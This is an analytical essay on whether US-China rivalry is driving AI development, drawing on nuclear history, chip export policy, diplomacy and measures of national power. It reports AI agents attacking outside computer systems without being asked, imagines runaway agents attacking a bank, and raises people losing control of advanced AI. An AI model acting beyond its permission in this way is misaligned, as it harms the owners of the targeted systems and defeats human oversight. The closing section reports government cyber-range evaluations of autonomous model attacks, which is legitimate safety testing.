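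From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told his Soviet counterpart that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets kept stalling. Such remarks achieved little. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin.

Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear monopoly before it ended. According to the historian Gian Gentile, the idea of preventive war was widespread among American air power planners. Leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first would have violated a powerful American ideal. The United States was the declining state in the commitment problem, but it did not attack.

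One reason is that the monopoly was much weaker than it looked. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), a student-journal paper that draws on standard histories of the Air Force, describes how little the United States could have done with its atomic bombs. In 1947 the Strategic Air Command had only 22 aircraft able to carry them. A war plan from that year, Broiler, called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. Even if every aircraft had reached its target, the command could not have dropped all 34 in one wave. Some targets were so far away that crews would not have had enough fuel to return.

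The planners expected to have at least 100 bombs, but in June 1948 the stock was barely 50. Few officers knew this, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the number secret even from most of the military. Crews also had outdated and often inaccurate information about their targets. The Air Force relied heavily on interviews with German, Austrian and Japanese veterans who had fought the Soviets, and the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949.

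A war would also have been long and destructive. According to the historian David Holloway, a committee of the American military chiefs reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have advanced into Western Europe. Battle counts 250 Soviet and Eastern European divisions in 1948, against fewer than 20 Western ones.

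*Historical Trends on Preemption* gives more weight to morality, and considers Americans' strong aversion to starting wars probably the most important reason the United States did not attack. It also credits the diplomat George Kennan's argument that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. Military weakness and moral aversion both favoured restraint during the monopoly, so it is hard to tell from those years which mattered more. The year after it ended provides slightly better evidence. In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy, judged that the United States probably had enough atomic weapons to strike a powerful blow and open the way to victory in a long war. The United States still did not attack, though the prospect of a long war was also a good reason not to.

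Complacency probably also helped restrain the United States, because a government that expects its advantage to last for years has less reason to use it immediately. In November 1948 American officials estimated that the Soviet Union would match Western nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1955. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*.

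The delay between inventing a weapon and having enough of it to use in war is probably the part of this history most relevant to AI. By the time the United States had enough bombs and bombers for a large attack, it no longer had a nuclear monopoly. An AI laboratory might face a similar delay if using its discoveries required building drones or missiles, but probably not if the discoveries were tools for cyber operations.

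### A technology that companies lead

The atomic bomb had one buyer, the US government, whereas AI companies sell to customers in many countries and use the revenue to fund further development. The Manhattan Project is therefore good evidence that fear of a rival can lead a government to build a technology that nobody would have built commercially, but weak evidence that AI development depends on such fear. AI's funding is more like that of electricity and the steam engine, which inventors and private firms developed for profit.

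A lead in AI would also be harder to recognise. The destruction of Hiroshima showed the world that the United States had a new weapon, but a company might have a much stronger AI in its laboratory for months while its rivals, and perhaps its own government, knew only about the products on sale. Foreign competitors would still learn far more about AI from commercial products than they could learn about the bomb in 1945, so any monopoly might be shorter.

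President Truman could decide whether to threaten the Soviet Union with the bomb because the US government owned it. If a company owned the leading AI, the government would first have to obtain access and train people to use the system, which could slow a preventive attack by the leading state. But private ownership would not necessarily reassure rivals, who might assume that the government could take over the company whenever it wished.

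### Racing on mistaken estimates

The Manhattan Project started from an exaggerated fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from having one, but the United States finished its own and used it against Japan. A programme that starts from a mistaken estimate can thus continue for other reasons after people discover the mistake.

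In the late 1950s, American intelligence officials overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would build intercontinental missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In 1958 the officials thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Its lead was one of the reasons the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

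Forecasts of the Soviet economy were wrong too. In the 1960s, Paul Samuelson's best-selling economics textbook projected that Soviet output would overtake American output by the mid-1980s, but it never did. The projection extended a fast growth rate that did not last. By official figures, which may have been too high, the Soviet economy grew by an average of 7% a year between 1950 and 1970.

When rivals kept their weapons programmes secret, American officials made errors in both directions. They overestimated German progress on the atomic bomb and the number of Soviet missiles, but underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build a bomb. The overestimate of Soviet missiles, known as the missile gap, suggests that better observation can correct an error within a few years, although by then a government may have committed to a larger arsenal. Satellites can photograph data centres as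 well as missile launchers, but they cannot show how capable an AI system is.

### Sixteen rising powers

The political scientist Graham Allison compiled the best-known set of power transitions. He named the danger of war between a rising power and a ruling power Thucydides's Trap, after the ancient historian who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Of Allison's 16 cases since the late fifteenth century, 12 ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunified Germany since 1990.

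According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's team tried to include every case in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. The team argued that the usual problem of selection bias did not arise because it was not taking a sample, but acknowledged that scholars have no agreed way to measure national power. It followed leading histories and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements between them. A conflict counted as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year.

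If war and peace were equally likely in such contests, 12 or more wars in 16 cases would occur only about 4% of the time, so the result would be meaningful if the method were sound. *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) argues that the method is unsound because Allison's rules do not specify how large or how fast a shift in power must be. For example, nobody could tell from the rules whether to include a rising power that closed a fifth of the economic gap in 10 years, or one that took 50.

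The choice of cases affects the result. Allison's project lists 14 more candidates, seven of which ended in war. Including them would give 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63% instead of 75%. If war and peace were equally likely, 19 or more wars in 30 cases would occur about 10% of the time. Among the cases since the mid-twentieth century, Hanania counts one war in seven. He argues that nobody can say which set is right without clear definitions, and he does not claim that the larger one is.

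Hanania's most serious objection is that Allison chose countries that were already rivals. He compares this to picking the most aggressive people in a bar, counting how often they fight, and drawing conclusions about any two strong people. A country that grows rich without challenging the leading power, as Japan did after 1945, is left out. Allison's 75% figure cannot show how often a shift in power leads to war, because many peaceful shifts are missing.

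Conditions have also changed over five centuries. Nuclear weapons, satellites and quick communication between leaders may have made war between great powers less likely. The Belfer Center itself reports that most historians credit fear of nuclear destruction with preventing direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Others point to the distance between the two countries, better reconnaissance, or limits both sides accepted on how they would compete.

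Allison agrees that 16 cases are too few to establish laws or satisfy statisticians, but he has still written that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China is more likely than not. The cases are also not fully independent. The Second World War counts twice, once for Germany and once for Japan, and Germany is the rising power in four of the 16. The 75% figure is also the share of whole contests that ended in war, and some contests lasted for generations. Over a 50-year contest, a 75% chance of war works out to less than 3% a year.

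The labels "rising" and "ruling" also do not always describe what the attacker feared. By 1914 Germany had been rising relative to Britain for decades, but it expected to fall behind Russia. Observers thought the Russian army would be three times the size of Germany's by 1917. New French-funded railways would let Russia mobilise in two weeks instead of the six that German planners had assumed. Many German leaders favoured a preventive war while they could still win. In 1941 Japan was also a rising power by Allison's classification, but it attacked the United States after an American oil embargo had left it facing rapid decline. Both behaved like the declining states in the theory of preventive war.

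Scholars of power transition theory, which dates from the 1950s, still disagree about who starts these wars and when. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong et al., 2020) discusses a book by the political scientist Steve Chan that criticises both the theory and Allison's work. One reviewer, Jack Levy, explains that the theory's founder, A.F.K. Organski, first expected the rising power to attack before it caught up. Organski and a colleague later found that it attacked after overtaking its rival, but some more recent work has returned to the earlier answer. Levy regards an attack by the rising power and a preventive war by the declining one as separate routes to war.

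Chan shows that great powers have often fought without a power transition, and that some transitions have passed peacefully. Levy agrees that a transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, but notes that it could still make war much more likely. Power transition theory also holds that a rising state fights only if it is dissatisfied with the existing order. This would explain the peace between Britain and the United States, because the Americans were arguably content with the order and wanted only a larger share of its benefits. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure dissatisfaction before a war begins.

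The peaceful cases follow no simple rule about speed either. Britain had decades to adjust to American growth, and gave way in disputes such as those over Venezuela and Alaska. Its prime minister, Lord Salisbury, regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced American power. By 1904 the head of the Royal Navy thought that Britain would certainly lose a war with the United States and that preparing for one was a waste of time. The balance of power between Spain and Portugal, by contrast, changed suddenly after Columbus's first voyage. The two countries avoided war by dividing the new lands in a 1494 treaty. Neither could easily afford to fight, and their monarchs feared excommunication by the pope, who had proposed the first dividing line. No institution today has comparable authority over both the United States and China.

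Chan also worries that talk of dangerous transitions could help to cause a war, if it persuades leaders that conflict is inevitable.

### What so few cases can support

The European conquests count against the view that growth must accelerate before power shifts, and American industrialisation counts against the view that military power must shift first. A single clear counterexample is enough to disprove either view, but these two cases cannot show how likely each order is for AI, because nobody knows which of them AI resembles more.

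The historian Francis Gavin doubts that history can provide the general lessons policymakers want. In *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (2019), he writes that good historians pay attention to uncertainty, context and whatever does not generalise. In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), he finds that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain important choices American leaders have made about nuclear weapons. Scholars who cannot fully explain those choices, even with decades of archives, can hardly predict how a government with a monopoly on superintelligence would behave.

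Patterns that appear in very different cases deserve more weight than the count of wars. American industry outgrew Britain's decades before the American navy could challenge the British one, and the United States had atomic bombs before it had the aircraft and intelligence to use them well. In both cases, the advantage took years to become usable military force. Leaders also repeatedly misjudged their rivals, including the German and Soviet atomic bomb programs, Soviet missiles, and Japan's willingness to take risks. It is therefore reasonable to expect some delay between an AI breakthrough and a shift in military power, and to distrust confident estimates of a rival's progress. The delay could be much shorter than before if AI helps with its own adoption.

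## How far governments are driving AI development

Private companies fund and direct most of the work on the most advanced AI systems in the United States. The government has so far done little to pay for these systems or decide what they are for, whereas competition between states led it to do both for the atomic bomb. China's government steers its companies more firmly, but it puts more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI. Rivalry between the two states shows more clearly in their decisions about chips, permits and rules.

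### American policy and private money

Even the AGI programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 would have relied on companies. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms, and the Defense Department to give their supplies its highest priority rating. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, instead called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies. It left companies to decide what to build and to find the money.

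The US federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, while private investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024, about 33 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the federal figure leaves out military research and the private figure covers much more than research. Private fundraising has since grown. In September 2026 OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), about nine times the federal figure.

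These investors have a large commercial motive. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has put the market it could serve at $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States. A market of that size would attract money even if China had no AI industry. Karpf describes the present contest as a race among a few companies for market share and investors' cash.

A government can have more influence than its spending suggests. A permit costs the Treasury almost nothing, but it may allow a company to open a data centre a year earlier. A decision not to regulate can have a similar effect. In September 2026, after a series of safety failures at AI companies, Trump and six firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement is voluntary and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing",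 including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, though the text mentions possible future laws.

The accord's title is easy to misread because, on the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "AI". When American officials speak of a contest over super intelligence, they may therefore mean chatbots, drones or chips. Such talk is not evidence that the government is trying to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

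### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 tested whether the government or the companies control the technology. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. The department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

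Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry. The company still refused. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case went on. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

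This left the government with considerable power over military use, because it could punish one supplier and turn to another, but it gained much less power over development. Anthropic went on training and selling its models, and by September it was preparing to sell shares at a possible valuation of more than $2 trillion. A contract worth up to $200 million is a minor source of income for a company of that size. Amodei signed the White House accord that month, although he told reporters it was only "a start".

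The dispute suggests that the government was not putting the race with China above everything else, since a government with that priority would be reluctant to drive a leading developer out of its own agencies. But it may have been establishing its authority early, before the technology became more important. The threat to use the Defense Production Act supports that reading, and it gives foreign governments some reason to assume that Washington could take control of a private AI project in an emergency. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so the dispute did not settle whether a company could have resisted.

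### What China is aiming for

CNAS considered four interpretations of China's AI policy and found that none was enough by itself. It describes China's approach as a messy, still-developing mixture in which AGI may never become the central goal.

The evidence that China wants AGI comes largely from its companies and research institutes. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's aim, and in 2025 the head of Alibaba set out a path to superintelligence. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have documented Chinese programmes that pursue general intelligence through approaches other than large language models, such as AI that learns by acting through a body or AI that imitates the brain. Local governments support some of this work.

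National policy puts more emphasis on adoption. Under the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, China's State Council wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers industry, science, consumer goods and public services. A factory can help meet these targets with a cheap model that is a year behind the best. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, practical constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities push Chinese developers to compete differently from American ones. Efficient models and robots are the main examples.

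It is hard to tell how much of this is by choice. A company with few advanced chips has to make its models efficient, whatever its ambitions, and might train much larger ones if it had more chips. Robotics is ambiguous too. A manufacturing country can pursue it as a practical alternative to AGI, but the researchers CSET describes see it as a way to reach AGI.

If the Chinese government believed that a few months' lead in AGI would be decisive, it would want its companies to buy every advanced chip the US would sell them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of the best chips it was allowed to buy. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry. If he is right, Beijing accepts slower progress now in return for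 independence later, which makes more sense in a long industrial contest than in a short race to AGI. But Bessent had a political reason to play down the sales. Chinese firms could also rent computing power in other countries, so a small number of orders does not prove a lack of demand.

### Who tells the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American actors have largely created the story of a race to AGI between the United States and China. In his view, American companies, officials and commentators were already treating the race as a fact when there was little evidence that China was taking part. The story is useful to companies that want public support or fewer rules. It could also come true if Chinese leaders hear that Americans are racing for a decisive advantage and decide they must do the same.

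A Chinese official could read some American policy advice as proof of a race. Despite its doubts about Beijing's aims, CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first. These are contingency plans, and CNAS also wants diplomatic channels.

One reply is that China could be dangerous without having started a race to AGI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that the world must slow AI's improvement. One reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits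 on speed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He expects Chinese projects to take less care over alignment, and thinks that even if they avoided an accident, they could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

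This rule makes Amodei's plan depend on its hardest step. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If American companies were eight months ahead, the rule would let them slow down by up to eight months, and they could gain the rest of the time only through an agreement with China or by slowing China down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he therefore supports both coordination with China on safety and strict controls on chip exports. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

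Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he finds the rest of Amodei's argument incomplete. He asks what a lead consists of, since the country with the best models may not be the one with AI in the most factories and vehicles. He notes that by available estimates the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources define a data centre differently. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that people may lose control of advanced AI, yet assuming when he writes about China that the same systems will obey their governments. Bauschard adds that a commanding American lead could tempt Beijing into a preventive war.

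The last two objections are more serious. Amodei could answer the first with more detail, since a large gap in cyber attack or drones would matter whatever happened elsewhere. But if advanced AI is as hard to control as he believes, a Chinese system might endanger everyone, including China, before it became a weapon, which would give Beijing its own reason to agree to limits.

Other critics think Amodei concedes too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump against him. Karpf objects from the opposite direction that the head of the company now winning the commercial race should not set that race's pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who run two competitors, both responded favourably to the proposal, which is mild evidence that the leading companies feel trapped by competition with one another as well as with China.

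Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right about where the story came from even if the danger is real. American companies may have exaggerated China's interest in AGI for their own benefit, and China may have become more interested since. CNAS's finding that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing is equally consistent with that sequence and with Chinese leaders noticing that AI had become more capable.

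### Selling chips to a rival

The United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, later tightened the rules, and then partly relaxed them. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip from the American company Nvidia. In January 2026 his administration began to consider export applications case by case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

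The US government also took a share of the proceeds. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, on which the tariff would have come to about $600 million.

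In November, within days of Huang's resignation, the Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres. Nvidia announced the next day that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had no current plans to resume. Its interim chief executive gave no reason. Bessent still described the H200 as the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, so the halt may have been the company's decision, a result of weak demand, or both.

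For most of the year, the United States sold its main rival a product it had earlier treated as too dangerous to export. A government fully convinced that the winner of an AI race would dominate the world would have been very unlikely to do so for $600 million a quarter. Supporters of the sales also argued on strategic grounds that American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, whereas a ban would create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers.

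Chinese commentators make a similar prediction. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes experts who think American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. Bessent considers Chinese chipmakers many years behind. Both views may be right. The controls would then slow Chinese AI for some years and strengthen Chinese industry afterwards, so their effect on the world's progress towards transformative AI could change direction over time.

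### Talks between Washington and Beijing

While they competed over chips, the two governments began to talk about the dangers of AI. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026.

| Meeting | What it produced on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An instruction to officials to set up a channel for further talks |
| Washington, September | A channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits |
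| Shenzhen, November | An agreement that humans should be involved in major military decisions |
| Miami, December (planned) | Nothing yet; trade is expected to dominate |

The Washington meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but it had useful practical results. Besides the AI channel, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis. Wang Zichen, a Beijing analyst, saw these working-level arrangements as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

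An incident channel addresses accidents and misunderstandings. If an American company's runaway AI agents attacked a Chinese bank, for example, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. The channel would not slow AI development or help against a deliberate bid for superiority.

American policy on cooperation has also been inconsistent. About a week after the Washington summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November, Bessent expected the new dialogue to include sharing testing methods, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Sharing these methods would go further than a hotline because it could help each side recognise dangerous behaviour in its own models.

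The Shenzhen agreement extends one from 2024, in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers more kinds of force, but its limits are vague. Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and once of "major" operations, and a drone swarm defending a ship might count as the first but not the second. Neither government can easily check what software the other's weapons use. Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

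Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" in which countries would promise to keep humans in control of AI, disclose risks and incidents, and accept independent checks. Britain plans to seek support for it when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The proposal matters here mainly as a sign that a middle AI power sees an opening for diplomacy. It has no force unless the United States and China accept it, and Burnham has not settled how anyone would verify compliance.

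None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. The two countries can take them and still race, just as the Soviet Union and the United States kept building missiles after installing a hotline in 1963. But the steps count against the view that the rivalry leaves no room for cooperation.

### Rivalry as a cause and as a justification

Rivalry speeds up AI development if it leads someone to do something they would otherwise have done later or not at all. If it only adds a patriotic reason for a plan that was already profitable, the plan would have gone ahead anyway. The following judgements are rough because nobody can observe a world in which the United States and China are not rivals.

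| Decision | Probable outcome without the rivalry |
|---|---|
| Private investment in large AI models | Mostly the same, because the expected profits are worldwide |
| American limits on chip exports to China | Few or none |
| China's programme to make its own AI chips | Smaller and less urgent |
| Faster permits for American data centres | Companies would still ask, with a weaker argument |
| Voluntary instead of binding rules for AI companies | Unclear, because companies also have commercial reasons to resist binding rules |

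On these judgements, rivalry has most clearly affected who gets chips and where they are made. It has probably had little effect on private investment, the largest item. Some of its effects slow AI development, at least in China and for a time.

However, rivalry with China can speed up AI development even when companies cite it only as a justification. Suppose a proposed law would delay each new model by three months for safety tests. Companies oppose it because delay is expensive, but the reason they give legislators is that China would overtake them. If legislators reject the law for that reason, AI arrives three months sooner because of the rivalry, although the companies' motive was commercial and the government spent nothing. This may be the most important way competition with China speeds up American AI, but it is also the hardest to measure, since legislators rarely have only one reason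 for a vote.

Statements about rivalry are weak evidence of motive because almost everyone makes them. Huang defended even his sales to China as good for the United States, telling an interviewer in April that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the country. Decisions in which profit and rivalry conflict are better evidence. Nvidia chose to sell, and the government allowed the sales and collected its tariff, then tightened the rules in November. Anthropic gave up military business over two restrictions on use, which neither profit nor rivalry with China easily explains.

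Governments could quickly take a larger role if officials came to believe that AI would soon determine which country dominated. They might then pay for the largest training runs, keep the best models for themselves or take over a company's laboratory. The Manhattan Project grew from a small research effort into a huge industrial enterprise within three years. Washington already has some of the legal means to take such steps, as the threat against Anthropic showed, and a state-run project could use data centres that private investors had already paid for.

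## Whether the balance of military and industrial power has moved

The balance of industrial power has moved towards China over the past few decades, and AI had little to do with it. China passed the United States in manufacturing around 2010, before the deep-learning boom. AI has since given the United States a large lead in computing, and it has changed how armies choose targets, guide drones and break into networks. It is harder to tell whether any of this has changed the likely outcome of a war between the two countries, partly because the usual measures of power don't include AI.

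### Three ways to measure power

The simplest measure is total output. At market exchange rates, the United States produced about $29 trillion in 2024 and China about $19 trillion. But a dollar buys more in China, and adjusting for prices raises China's output to about $38 trillion. Market rates are a better guide to what a country can buy abroad, while adjusted figures better reflect what it can get from its own workers, including soldiers and shipbuilders.

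The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which many political scientists use, averages a state's share of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. In 2024 the United States had about 37% of the world's military spending but only 4% of its steel production, while China had about 12% of the spending and 53% of the steel. Averaging approximate shares for all six gives China a score of 23% and the United States 12%. Steel accounts for most of the gap, and without it the scores would be about 17% and 14%.

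The political scientist Michael Beckley objects that both measures count gross resources. A country of 1.4 billion people has to feed, police and care for them before it can use anything abroad. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of Beckley's book, explains that he subtracts each country's liabilities from its assets. For a simpler index, he takes output per person as a rough measure of military efficiency and multiplies it by total output. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces this formula to the economic historian Paul Bairoch.

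| Measure, with figures for 2024 | Leader | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Output at market exchange rates | United States | 1.6 to 1 |
| Output adjusted for prices | China | 1.3 to 1 |
| CINC | China | 1.9 to 1 |
| Beckley's index, market exchange rates | United States | 10 to 1 |
| Beckley's index, adjusted for prices | United States | 2.4 to 1 |

Some historical evidence supports Beckley. China had far more people than Britain in 1840, and a larger economy, but lost the First Opium War. But his index can give odd results. A country of 10 million people who each produce $100,000 a year gets the same score as a country of a billion people who each produce $10,000, although the second country's output is ten times as large. The first might have the better air force, but it probably wouldn't win a long war that depended on industrial output. CINC is probably the better measure for that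 kind of war, while Beckley's index is probably better for a short war that depends on advanced equipment.

Which country leads depends on the measure, but China has gained relative to the United States on all of them. In 2000, American output was more than eight times China's at market exchange rates, and the American lead on Beckley's index was about 320 to 1. The United States has regained some ground at market rates since 2021, mainly because of higher American inflation, a strong dollar and the collapse of China's property boom.

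None of these measures includes computing. If AI doubled the productivity of every weapons designer in one country, that country's CINC score would stay the same. *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* (Tellis, 2000) was already a response to the suspicion that the old indices no longer fitted modern economies. CSET argues that AI will probably change which resources make a state powerful, as the railways made coal and iron ore more valuable. A state could therefore gain or lose power while every figure in the table stayed the same. For instance, if AI did most office work, a large educated population would be less of an advantage and a large electricity supply would be more of one.

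### Factories, ships, power stations and chips

Most of the industrial quantities that matter in a war change slowly, so figures from 2024 still show who is ahead. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates the spending figures, and the International Federation of Robotics collects the robot figures.

| | United States | China | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending | $997 billion | About $314 billion | Small |
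| Share of world manufacturing | About 17% | About 28% | Almost none |
| Share of merchant shipbuilding | About 0.1% | More than half | Almost none |
| New industrial robots | About 34,000 | About 295,000 | Small so far |
| Commercial drones | Small share of world output | Roughly 70–80% of world output | Small |
| Electricity generated | About 4,400 TWh | About 10,100 TWh | Small |
| Share of the world's new AI computing, 2022–2026 | 72% | About 10% | Nearly all |

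The United States spends about three times as much on its armed forces as China does. The real gap is smaller, since China pays its soldiers and shipyard workers less. China's military budget has grown every year for three decades, largely because its economy has grown. AI has so far affected private budgets much more than military ones. Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 (Chan 2026). That is about two-thirds of the American military budget of 2024, and more than four times the roughly $140 billion the Defense Department spent on research, development and testing in 2025, by Pruet and colleagues' figures.

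China's most lopsided lead is in shipbuilding. The US Navy has estimated that China's shipyards have more than 200 times the capacity of American ones. This figure exaggerates the difference in naval power, because most of the capacity is for cargo ships and American warships are on average larger and better armed. Shipyard capacity would matter more in a long war, when both navies would need to repair damaged ships and replace lost ones. China's lead came from subsidies, cheap steel and decades of foreign orders.

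China's lead in drones came from its phone and camera industries, which already made small motors, batteries and sensors cheaply. The US Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year in late 2025 and wanted at least a million within two to three years. Ukraine made about two million in 2024.

AI may soon matter more for robots. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed motion and need little AI, but humanoid robots depend on it. According to Chan, the Chinese firm Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. He thinks American companies have the best models for controlling robots and the leading self-driving cars, but may struggle to match China's volume of production. If so, better AI software might strengthen China because it has more factories, even if American companies wrote the software.

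China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States because it has more heavy industry and is still electrifying its homes and cars. Data centres, only some of which run AI, used about 4% of American electricity in 2023. AI has raised American demand for power more than it has changed either country's supply. The effect CSET describes could occur here, because China built its power stations for other reasons and they would become more valuable if a shortage of electricity limited AI.

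Computing is the only entry that AI clearly explains, and the American export controls are also part of the explanation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, give the American and Chinese shares and report that the computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 60% of all the capacity ever added dates from the past year. If two countries started level and one of them got no new chips for a year, it would end the year with 40% as much computing as the other. A lead in computing can therefore appear or disappear within a year or two, whereas shipyards take decades to build up.

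Chan reports that Chinese-made chips made up 41% of China's market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another Chinese firm, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000. Each of these chips is much weaker than the best American chip, so the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Chinese manufacturers hoped to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, although they have to use older machines that waste more of each batch.

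### What AI can do in cyber operations

Among military uses of AI, cyberattack has progressed fastest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far AI models can get into them without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had planted a route through it.

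By December, two models had completed a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security and no planted route. AISI and a security firm spent five months building it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, in a median time of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

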